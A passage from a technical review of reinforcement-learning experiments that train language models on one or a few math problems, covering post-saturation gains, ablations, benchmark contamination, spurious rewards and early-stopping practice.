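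Reporting the best checkpoint also hides any later decline, because a run that peaks and collapses gets the same score as one that peaks and holds steady. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained on long written solutions, got worse after about 100 steps on the wind problem, but its reported result is still a gain of 6.9 points.

The comparison between training on one problem and on 1,209 is less affected, because the same rule applied to both. *AIPO* (2026) describes a cleaner procedure, which sets aside part of the training collection, tests every method on it every 10 steps, and chooses the checkpoint by that score alone. Wang and colleagues could have used the 1,208 problems from the same source that each single-problem run left unused. To show a decline, a paper also needs to report results from the last checkpoint.

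### The learning signal that remains

GRPO gives no signal when all the rollouts in a group are correct. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can keep learning from a solved problem because its accuracy approaches 100% without staying there. The entropy bonus keeps the responses varied, and a few of them are wrong.

At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups of 8 contain an error, or roughly 10 of the 128 groups in each step. The update from such a group mainly penalizes the mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, about one group per step still contains an error.

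The researchers copied the problem for a practical reason, but the copies also preserve the reward signal when accuracy is high. At 99% accuracy, more than nine steps in ten would carry no reward signal with a single group of 8 responses, while nearly every step carries some with 128 groups. The researchers also measured the gradient from the reward part of the objective, and its size stayed above zero after step 100.

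This explains why the weights keep changing but not why the changes help on other problems. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the entropy bonus makes the model try new ways of writing solutions, while the reward penalizes any that make it fail the problem it already solves. They call this implicit regularization. The late gibberish is somewhat hard to reconcile with this hypothesis, because the model still solved the training problem while producing it.

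*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) also describes learning from errors on saturated problems, which the model always solves. The method constructs wrong rollouts for these problems so that their groups again contain both correct and wrong rollouts. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7% over 80 steps, during which 443 more problems became saturated and joined the pool. The gain is from the whole training run, so it doesn't show how much the constructed errors contributed.

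### Removing parts of the objective

The objective in these runs combined a policy loss, weight decay, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The policy loss is the GRPO update based on rewards, and weight decay shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each update. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus each had a coefficient of 0.001. Wang and colleagues trained on the wind problem with different combinations of these parts and reported the best score on each exam.

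| Parts of the objective | Training accuracy saturates | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| Policy loss | yes | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Policy loss, weight decay | yes | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Policy loss, weight decay, KL penalty | yes | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| All four | yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| All four, with the entropy bonus tripled | yes | 73.6 | 15.4 |
| Policy loss, entropy bonus | yes | 75.6 | 17.1 |
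| Weight decay, KL penalty | no | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | no | 65.4 | 7.1 |
| Entropy bonus | no | 63.4 | 8.8 |

The policy loss alone produces most of the gain. Weight decay and the KL penalty make no measurable difference. The entropy bonus adds about 4 points on MATH-500 in both comparisons that isolate it. A single difference of that size could be noise, since each score has a standard error of 2 points, but finding it twice makes a real effect more likely.

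The bonus seems to matter mostly after saturation. The six-exam average improved little beyond step 150 without the bonus, but rose by another 2.3 points with it. Sampling the training responses at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, added 0.8 points. This fits the explanation that the remaining signal comes from occasional errors, because training without the bonus does less to encourage varied responses, and less varied responses include fewer errors.

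The last row of the table shows training with the entropy bonus alone, which gives the model no information about whether its answers are right. MATH-500 accuracy yet rose to 63.4% within 20 steps, before falling to zero as the responses became random. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early gain came from format correction. On AIME 2024, the bonus alone added about 2 points, compared with about 9 from policy loss alone, so the reward contributes something that the bonus can't.

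### Changing the stored answer

The researchers also changed the stored answer to the wind problem and kept all four parts of the objective.

| Stored answer | Training accuracy saturates | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original, slightly wrong) | yes | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (correct) | yes | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | yes | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| 929725 (wrong, and the model never gives it) | no | 64.4 | 9.6 |

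Correcting the answer from 12.8 to 12.7 made no clear difference. A rollout that ends in 12.8 usually contains the right method, so the reward reinforces that method along with the wrong last digit.

With 929725, no rollout in any group ever earns reward, so the policy loss contributes nothing and only the other three parts of the objective act on the model. The result, 64.4%, is close to the 65.4% that the model reached when trained without the policy loss.

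With 4 as the stored answer, the model learned to give it and scored about 7 points lower than with the answer it could never reach. The gap is more than two standard errors, even if the two scores are independent. To arrive at 4, a response has to abandon the correct calculation, and the reward reinforces whatever it does instead. This is the clearest evidence in the study that memorizing one wrong answer can damage performance on other problems. The 57.0% comes from the best checkpoint of its run, so the damage may have been greater by the end.

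Two problems in the main experiment also almost never earned reward, one because its stored answer was wrong and one because it was too hard. Training on them gave 54.0% and 45.0%, well below the 64.4% for the wind problem with an unreachable answer. The gain with little or no reward therefore varies a lot between problems.

Wrong answers do less harm when they are mixed with correct ones in a larger set. When 60% of the 1,209 problems had random wrong answers, the six-exam average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. At 90% wrong, which leaves about 120 correct answers, it fell to 31.2%, lower than the 35.0% from training on the wind problem alone. With PPO in place of GRPO, the corresponding gap was only 0.9 points.

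### Is this grokking?

Improvement long after a model has fitted its training data resembles an effect called grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks from scratch to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example was division modulo 97. The network saw half of the table, written in abstract symbols, and had to predict the rest. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect near step 1,000,000.

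Wang and colleagues argue that post-saturation generalization differs from grokking because grokking depends heavily on regularization such as weight decay, while their gains came from the policy loss and didn't change when they left out weight decay.

The experiment supports this less well than it seems to, because the weight decay was so small that removing it could hardly have changed the result. In AdamW, the usual optimizer, each update multiplies every weight by 1 − (learning rate × decay coefficient). Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and a coefficient of 0.01. Even with the eight updates per step that they describe, decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 0.016% over 2,000 steps. In most of Power and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate was 0.001 and the coefficient 1, so decay alone would shrink the weights by 63% over 1,000 updates.

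It also isn't settled whether grokking needs weight decay. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that small networks didn't grok without it, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) concludes that weight decay is the main control on whether and when grokking occurs. Power and colleagues also found that weight decay helped more than anything else they tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most other methods. But they trained their million-step example without weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin.

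Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show why this is possible in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has one core feature that determines the label but is very small, along with many larger noise features that have nothing to do with it. The model quickly fits its training labels using the noise. The contribution of the core feature, θ, grows much more slowly, and

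test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the noise weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy is near 50% while θ is close to zero and about 98% once θ is twice ‖w‖. As θ grows, it takes over the work of fitting the labels and the noise weights shrink, with no weight decay involved. The delay comes from the core feature being small. Strong weight decay can even prevent grokking, by holding θ down.

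The shapes of the curves give a better reason to separate the two effects. In grokking, accuracy on unseen examples stays near chance while the network fits its training data, and nearly all the improvement comes later. In the wind run, training and exam accuracy rose together, and only about a tenth of the MATH-500 gain came after step 60. The two effects also differ in what the training data can teach. Half of a division table contains enough information to work out the other half, but practice on one sail problem could not teach a model geometry or number theory. The later gains must draw on abilities the model already had, as Wang and colleagues also conclude.

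### Smaller gains on other models

Training on one problem matches training on 1,209 problems for only some models. The table gives the average over the six exams at the best checkpoint. Every single-problem run uses the wind problem.

| Model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 36.0 | not reported | 35.9 |
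| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | not reported | 19.8 |

Accuracy rises steadily with the number of training problems for both the distilled model and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. The distilled model also keeps improving for longer with 4 or 16 problems than with one.

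Llama, from a different family of models, gained only 1.5 points from training on the wind problem, which could be noise. Training on the full set did little better, so the similar results are weak evidence of how much a model can learn from one problem. Ten steps of training with the entropy bonus alone brought Llama to 19.5%, slightly above its result with the reward. Training was also unstable, and accuracy began to decline before step 200 in almost every Llama run, so there was no long period of improvement after saturation.

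In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the gains before and after saturation separately. They trained on eight mathematics problems, drawn at random from several levels of difficulty, and counted training as saturated when the reward first reached 99% of its highest value. They compared accuracy at that step with the best accuracy afterwards.

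| Model | Saturation step | MATH-500 gain before saturation | Further gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

Gains after saturation were close to zero, even though the measure takes the best later checkpoint, which biases it upward. As defined, the measure can't be negative, so the Llama figure must come from a slightly different calculation. The objective Rahman and colleagues give has a KL penalty but no entropy bonus, so their result agrees with the wind run without the bonus, where improvement also nearly stopped at saturation.

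Llama reached full reward first and gained least on the exam. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the reasoning in correct responses supported the answer, and found that it did much less often for Llama than for the Qwen models. They conclude that Llama memorized the answers to its eight problems. Its responses were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the difference.

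## How much of the single-problem gain was already in the model

Even if training on the wind problem mostly brings out abilities the model already had, it is unclear which ones. The model may have learned to end its responses with a readable answer, begun to recall exam questions from its pretraining text, or started to use mathematical skill it had rarely shown before.

### Reaching a readable answer

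Wang and colleagues measured the effect of readable answers by giving a response a reward of 1 if the checker could extract any final answer from it, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the results with ordinary training on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Training problems | Reward given for | MATH-500 | Six-exam average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no training | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem | any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
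| Wind problem | a correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems | any readable answer | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems | a correct answer | 73.6 | 35.9 |

On the six-exam average, rewarding any readable answer produced 11.6 of the 17.4 points that the model gained from training on the wind problem, and 11.1 of the 18.3 points that it gained from the full set of 1,209 problems. Format therefore accounts for about 67% of the gain from the single problem and 61% of the gain from the full set, leaving 5.8 and 7.2 points respectively.

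"Format" is a slightly misleading word for this, because much of the time the untrained model didn't reach a final answer at all. Only 60% of its MATH-500 responses contained the box in which the checker looks for an answer. Up to 40% ended in repetition, which can use up the token limit before the model gives an answer. The model rarely wrote the right answer where the checker would miss it. When Wang and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, look for the right answer anywhere in each response, it found one in 35.8% of responses, almost the same as the checker's 36.0%.

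The same measurements at later checkpoints of the wind run help to separate format from the rest.

| Step | Responses with an answer box | Correct according to QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 71.8% |
| 1,300 | 96.6% | 73.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement came while boxed answers were becoming more common. But after step 60, the share of responses with a box fell by 3 points while accuracy rose by 4 points (20 questions), so better formatting can't explain the later gain. That gain is small, about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent, though testing on the same questions probably makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

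Wang and colleagues also put the wind problem in the prompt, along with a solution the model had written, without changing any weights. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's six-exam average from 22.4% to 37.4%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 40.2%, so one worked example recovered 84% of the gain from training. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered 45%. Four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation suite did not improve the larger model's average, so the choice of example matters.

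Many training problems add little to the gain from format training alone. Of the 14 that the researchers tried one at a time, eight gave a MATH-500 score of 67.2% or less, at most about 2 points above the run that rewarded any readable answer. Training on the bare cube-root calculation gave a six-exam average only 1.3 points above format-only training on the full set. Format does not fully explain the gains from the better problems, such as the wind and circle ones.

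Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model averages 35.6% on the six exams, about what the base model reaches after training on one problem. The instruction-tuned version already finishes its answers reliably, and training it on the wind problem raised its average by only 1.5 points. Training it on all 1,209 problems raised it by 2.6.

### Exam questions in the pretraining text

Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where many exam questions are posted with solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models had seen the exam questions by showing them only the beginning of each one. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question word for word and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question and answered it incorrectly.

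The table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 40% of the text.

| Exam | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.2 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| AMC | 36.1 | 28.9 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given only 40% of the text of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 41.2% of the questions correctly. Given 60%, it answered 53.6% correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after these models, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1% when given 60% of the text. This pattern is hard to explain unless Qwen's pretraining text included MATH-500 and the older competitions.

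This contamination casts doubt on any MATH-500 gain, whether the model trained on one problem or thousands. But contamination alone can't explain the gain, because the untrained model had seen the questions too and still scored only 36%. Training must have made the stored material easier to use.

The exams without signs of contamination offer a rough check. On MinervaMath, the single-problem run scored 29.8% when only correct answers earned reward and 22.1% when any readable answer did, a difference of 21 questions out of 272, or about two standard errors. So the gain beyond format isn't confined to exams that Qwen can reproduce from memory. MinervaMath is an imperfect control, though, because its questions are reworded from MIT course materials. A model might have memorized the original solutions and still be unable to complete the reworded questions. AIME 2025 is a cleaner control but has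 too few questions to help, since the difference there is one question.

### Why random and wrong rewards can raise scores

Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 models improve on mathematics exams even when the reward has nothing to do with correctness. In the contamination study, Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this finding and tried to explain it. When they gave each response a reward of 1 with a probability of 50%, regardless of its content, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. It also rose when they rewarded a common wrong answer to each problem, while Llama gained little or got worse.

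Part of the rise comes from how the researchers prompted the untrained model. The base Qwen models do much worse when the question is put in a chat template, the standard format that marks who is speaking. Without the template, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one, so most of the apparent gain disappears when measured from that score.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a wider comparison, including a reward for readable answers, on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Each question in the "Operation" set defines a new arithmetic symbol that the model must apply. The last row shows the results of training on one problem chosen by Wang and colleagues' method.

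| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Llama, Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8 | 32.5 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Any readable answer | 55.3 | 31.5 | 37.2 | 68.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 26.8 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| Wrong answers | 57.0 | 26.4 | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 38.6 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Correct answers, one problem | 65.2 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

For Qwen on MATH-500, random and wrong rewards scored within about 2 points of the readable-answer reward, a difference no larger than noise. Memorized answers aren't needed to explain gains of that size. Training on one problem with a correct reward scored 9.9 points above the readable-answer run, and two further runs on one or two randomly chosen problems scored 3.4 and 7.7 points above it. These results replicate the gain beyond what formatting explains, on a different model and with a different training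 algorithm.

The Operation results are harder to explain because random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26 points, far more than the readable-answer reward did, even though neither model could complete any of these questions from partial prompts. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination isn't necessary for such gains. They think a model responds to poor rewards whenever it can already solve many of the questions within a few attempts.

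Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that random rewards can change a model because of GRPO's clipping rule. Without clipping, the updates should cancel out on average, since a response's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its old value, clipping allows only updates that push it back. A token that starts at 0.5 is therefore held between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. A token that is already very likely can never reach its upper limit, because that limit is above 1. The average push on it is therefore never downward, and it tends to become even more likely. The tokens of a memorized answer are already likely, so random rewards would strengthen them.

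This mechanism would strengthen anything the model already does confidently, including sound reasoning and good formatting, so its effect isn't specific to memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a different account, in which clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates, and got different results from the two checkpoints. Chance matches between rewards and correct responses can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints received the same matches. The outcome must depend on what each checkpoint had already learned. The input matters as well, since training on random tokens with no hint of a task produced little improvement.

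To test the contamination explanation on material that no model could have seen, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of 5 or 10 steps, with 700 for training and 300 for validation. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact-match reward would almost never pay out. They used a reward that falls as the model's answer a moves away from the true answer b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

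(They add a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable gains that were marginal at best and faded as the expressions got longer. Performance collapsed when the reward was inverted so that better answers earned less.

They take this as proof that contamination causes the gains from random rewards. The experiment does show that correct rewards can teach Qwen something on uncontaminated problems. But besides being new, the expressions differ from MATH-500 in difficulty and in the kind of reward. Random rewards also did raise scores on the Operation questions, which are likewise free of detectable contamination.

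### Switching off recall inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* provides more direct evidence of recall. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on wrong rewards. On MATH-500, the correct answers became easier for the model to predict during training, while the text as a whole became harder. For Llama and OLMo, both became harder to predict. We would expect Qwen's pattern if training had strengthened links between particular questions and stored answers but somewhat weakened its general language ability.

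The researchers then restored some of the original weights in the trained model and tested it on questions it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. Restoring one type of weight in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on these MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%. So these layers seem to matter for MATH-500, the older benchmark, but not for the newer LiveMathBench.

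The untrained model scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions, although the set was meant to contain questions it had failed. It must already have been able to answer most of them. Training added 20 points, and restoring the three layers removed 12 of those points.

In a more selective test, the researchers used a simple classifier to flag questions that the model seemed to be answering from memory, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19 for those questions only. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions and none of the 130 questions in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. With the intervention, the model no longer solved 19 of the 128, so recall through these neurons accounts for at least about 15% of the new answers. The true share could be much higher, because halving the activity may leave recall partly working, but the test doesn't show that most of the gain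 was recall.

MinervaMath only partly fits this account. The researchers treated it as contaminated because its scores had changed so much during training, and restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on its newly solved questions from 88% to 72%. But Qwen couldn't complete any MinervaMath question when given the first 40%. Either the model has memorized the material in a form that partial prompts don't detect, or these layers do more than retrieve exam answers.

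The same layers also mattered in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one most relevant to single-problem training. Restoring them reduced correct answers from 15 to 1 in a set of 38 MATH-500 questions. But these models were trained on wrong rewards, so a checkpoint from the wind run might rely on recall more or less than they do. Someone could test this with the published weights.

### One logic puzzle

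If training on a single problem works by bringing out existing skill, it should help only where the model already has that skill. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of generated logic puzzles that their Qwen and Llama models almost always failed at first. Training on the full set raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 42.6% and Llama's from 0.8% to 21.0%. After 300 training steps on one selected puzzle, both models scored 0.8%.

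Qwen never solved the selected puzzle in its initial rollouts, so it had no reward to learn from, which limits what this comparison shows. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles. Out of 16 initial attempts at each, Qwen had solved the first 5 times and the second once, and Llama had solved the first 3 times and the second once.

This time both models learned their training puzzle within a few dozen steps, and their accuracy rose on other puzzles of the same type but not on other types. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs, by contrast, training on one algebra problem improved the model's scores in every branch of MATH-500.

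Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on one problem draws on existing abilities rather than building new reasoning skills. Learning the answer format could also produce this pattern. Mathematics exams all ask for a short answer in the same kind of box, so learning to supply one helps on all of them. If each type of puzzle needs its own answer layout, learning one layout would help only with that type. Rewarding any readable answer to the same two puzzles, whether or not it is correct, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the format.

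The measure of fit between model and task, pass@k before training, predicts fairly well where training on one problem will help, but it doesn't show what the training changes. On Operation, where Llama counts as a good fit, training it on one problem gave exactly the same score as training it with random rewards, so there is no sign that the problem's content contributed anything in that case.

### Llama, distilled models and later replications

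Wang and colleagues respond to the suspicion that Qwen is a special case mainly by arguing that training on one problem also helps other models. The evidence from Llama is thin. Training on the wind problem helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct no more than an entropy bonus alone did, though training on the wind and circle problems together raised its average by 3.5 points. The larger Llama in the *Mirage or Method?* experiments showed no clear gain on MATH-500 in any of its three runs on one or two problems.

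The distilled model's 6.9-point gain from the wind problem is better evidence. But the study gives no readable-answer comparison for this model, so some of the gain could come from finishing more often within the token limit. DeepSeek also built the model on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so it may have inherited the same memorized exams.

Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, came across the effect by accident while testing a method that saves moderately difficult problems and reuses them later in training. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it made no difference whether the minimum gap before reusing a problem was 2 steps or 20. They then trained the model on the same 32 problems at every step, and it did as well as or better than a model trained on 13,000.

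They blamed the model's known response to random rewards, called their own comparisons invalid and warned other researchers not to rely on Qwen2.5-Math alone. Their explanation is doubtful, because the 32 problems had real answers and the rewards were meaningful. The warning is still sound, because if a model improves by the same amount under every training method, researchers can't use it to tell which method is better.

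On Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, the reuse method raised accuracy faster at first but levelled off earlier than ordinary training. In two of three comparisons, ordinary training eventually reached an accuracy about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused problems too often and that the models overfit. They allowed at most 15 reuses per problem, far fewer than in the single-problem runs, so tolerance for repetition may be partly specific to Qwen2.5-Math.

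*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained for 100 passes on one MATH-500 problem at a time, with a reward based on its own confidence. For each of the six training problems, the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Even so, the model went from wrong to right on two other MATH-500 problems, apparently because greater confidence helped where it already favored the right answer. Two selected problems are very little evidence, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found signs that a larger Qwen3 model, too, had memorized exams.

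### What is left of the gain after saturation

Together, these results give a rough breakdown of the gain in the wind run. Rewarding any readable answer brought the six-exam average to 29.2%. The run that rewarded correct answers reached about 31.6% soon after saturation and peaked at 35.0%. So the model gained about 2.4 points beyond format by soon after saturation, and another 3.4 points by the peak. Those 3.4 points are the post-saturation generalization that needs explaining, but choosing the best checkpoint inflates them by an unknown amount.

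At step 500, the circle run was still about 3 points below the format-only level, so perhaps 3 of the 9.9 points it gained afterward came from delayed improvement in format. The other 6.5 or so are above that level and are the strongest evidence that something other than format improved after saturation.

Some of this late improvement may come from the model recalling exam questions, because three of the six exams show signs of contamination in closely related models. Recall is unlikely to explain all of it, since Wang and colleagues report that accuracy on MinervaMath also kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off. However, Rahman and colleagues found almost no improvement after saturation when they trained on eight problems without an entropy bonus, and the other replications don't report results before and after saturation separately.

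The evidence therefore still supports a small late gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most likely from better use of skills the model already had. It also still supports the finding that 2,000 steps on one problem did not ruin this model's performance on others. We can't safely assume either result holds for other models, because Llama and the distilled model began to decline within 200 steps. A cleaner test would repeat the wind and circle runs with the entropy bonus, on a model whose pretraining text is public, and compare, on newly written questions, the checkpoint at saturation with the last one.

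## Detecting the decline and responding to it

The number of passes over the training problems before held-out accuracy stalls varies so widely that a developer can't choose a safe number in advance. The developer can instead test the model on unseen problems throughout the run, and stop training or change the training problems when accuracy stalls.

### Held-out problems from two sources

The basic precaution is to set aside part of the prompt set before training. In their October 2026 study of momentum, Wang and colleagues held out 1,000 of the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems, about 6%, for validation. A score of 44% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 9 points on a 30-question exam.

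The same check should score the training and held-out problems, and the sampling settings should match, so that differences in measurement don't look like overfitting. Baroian and Berger, for example, sampled training rollouts at random but tested with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. Training reward and test accuracy can then differ even without overfitting. A developer can avoid this by periodically testing the model on 1,000 of its training problems in the same way as on the 1,000 held-out ones.

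As the theory-of-mind experiments showed, a developer also needs a test from another source, because held-out problems share the peculiarities of the collection they came from. All the DAPO answers, for example, are whole numbers. In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the DAPO problems with a method that adds new versions of them. On AIME 2024, where answers are also whole numbers, the model scored 53.3%, compared with 33.3% after ordinary training. On MATH-500, which has other kinds of answers, it scored 75.6%, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training and 82.6% before any training. When the researchers added 8,000 problems with more varied answers, the MATH-500 score rose to 88.6%. A validation set of DAPO problems would not have revealed the decline, so the outside test should preferably use a different answer format.

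### How the test itself can change the verdict

A test result also depends on how the evaluation program finds the answer in a response. In a small experiment from 2026, a researcher trained a model with half a billion parameters on 100 GSM8K problems and compared three extraction rules. The lenient rule accepts a response if the right number appears anywhere in it. The last-number rule reads only the final number, and the strict rule reads only a number inside answer tags. On the same 500 responses from the untrained model, measured accuracy was 38% with the lenient rule, 27% with the last-number rule and 9% with the strict rule. A larger language model that read the responses judged 28% of them correct.

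When the researcher rewarded answers under the lenient rule, accuracy by that rule rose from 38% to 50%. But the share of responses with the answer tags that the strict rule requires fell from 39% to 6%, so accuracy under the strict rule can't have ended above 6%.

Decoding made a similar difference in a run that rewarded responses based on their last number. Accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose from 27% to 33%, but accuracy under greedy decoding fell from 46% to 32%. The tests also differed in grading, because a language model graded the greedy responses. Decoding was probably the main difference, since the untrained model also scored about 44% under greedy decoding when graded by the last-number rule.

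The fall on the greedy test could be chance, because it amounts to seven answers out of 50 and the researcher used a single random seed for every run. The extraction result is harder to dismiss as chance because it follows from how the extraction rules work. A developer who changes the extractor or the decoding setting partway through a run can create or hide a decline in measured accuracy.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested well-known models under standardized settings. The AIME 2024 scores of two models differed from their published scores by 7.9 and 6.1 points, differences larger than many of the declines that researchers attribute to overfitting.

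### Stopping on held-out accuracy

In early stopping, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, tests each one on the held-out problems, and ends the run when the best score hasn't improved for a set number of tests. The best checkpoint becomes the final model. Its reported score should come from problems not used to choose it.

In Chen and colleagues' 20-pass run, stopping after the fifth pass would have cut training by three quarters with almost no loss of average accuracy, and pass@256 would have fallen less. This stopping point was chosen in hindsight. A real stopping rule would need a few more passes to establish that accuracy had levelled off.

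The size of the validation set determines how small a decline the rule can detect. If two checkpoints are about equally accurate, the standard error of the difference between their scores is roughly

√(d / n)

where n is the number of problems and d is the share that exactly one of the checkpoints gets right. With d at 10%, this is 1 point for 1,000 problems and 5.8 points for 30. A developer could therefore act on a fall of about 2 points with the larger set, but would need a fall of more than 11 points on a 30-question exam.

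Stopping too early can also lower the final accuracy. In the single-problem run on the circle problem, much of the gain in exam accuracy came after step 500, and a rule that stopped training after a few tests without improvement might have missed it. If compute allows, it is safer to continue for a while and go back to an earlier checkpoint if accuracy doesn't recover.

A plateau in training reward is a poor signal for when to stop training. It can come too early, as in the single-problem runs, or too late, as in the 45-pass run. In another run Verma mentions, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

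Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, nevertheless propose a reward-based rule, mainly to save compute. Training stops when

(reward now − reward k steps ago) / (reward now − reward at the start) ≤ δ

If reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.60, and 0.006 of that rise came in the last k steps, the ratio of recent to total improvement is 2%. Researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Most of the improvement in reward came early, and they conclude that training beyond 70 to 80% of a single pass through the data gains very little.

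The experiment measured only training reward during a single pass through the problems, not held-out accuracy. The rule is reasonable in that setting, but the experiment provides no evidence about overfitting from repeated problems, because each appeared only once.

Tu and colleagues suggest monitoring calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and considering stopping training if it worsens while reward is still rising. They compare 14-billion-parameter models on factual questions. An ordinary instruction-tuned model left 1,136 questions unanswered, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On questions both attempted, the instruction-tuned model had an accuracy of 12.5% and a calibration error of 0.60, while the reinforcement learning version had an accuracy of 10.0% and a calibration error of 0.68. A model fine-tuned on written solutions showed almost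 the same pattern, so poor calibration is a warning about reasoning training in general and can't identify overfitting.

Early stopping limits the harm but doesn't help the model learn anything more. Restarting from a fine-tuned checkpoint, as in RLoop, or adding an entropy bonus may let the model keep improving for longer. Both methods keep the same training problems, while the remaining options change them.

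### Dropping solved problems

Many training programs discard problems that the model always solves, as *DAPO* does with dynamic sampling. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how few problems remain by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 12,000 MATH problems with 8 rollouts each. The share of problems with only correct rollouts passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at around 75%. Another 5% or so had only wrong rollouts, which left about 20%, or 2,400 problems, that the model could still learn from.

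Finding those problems takes compute, because the program can discard a problem only after generating responses to it. To fill a batch of 256 useful problems at that stage, it would have to generate 10,240 rollouts on about 1,280 problems, five times as many as for an unfiltered batch.

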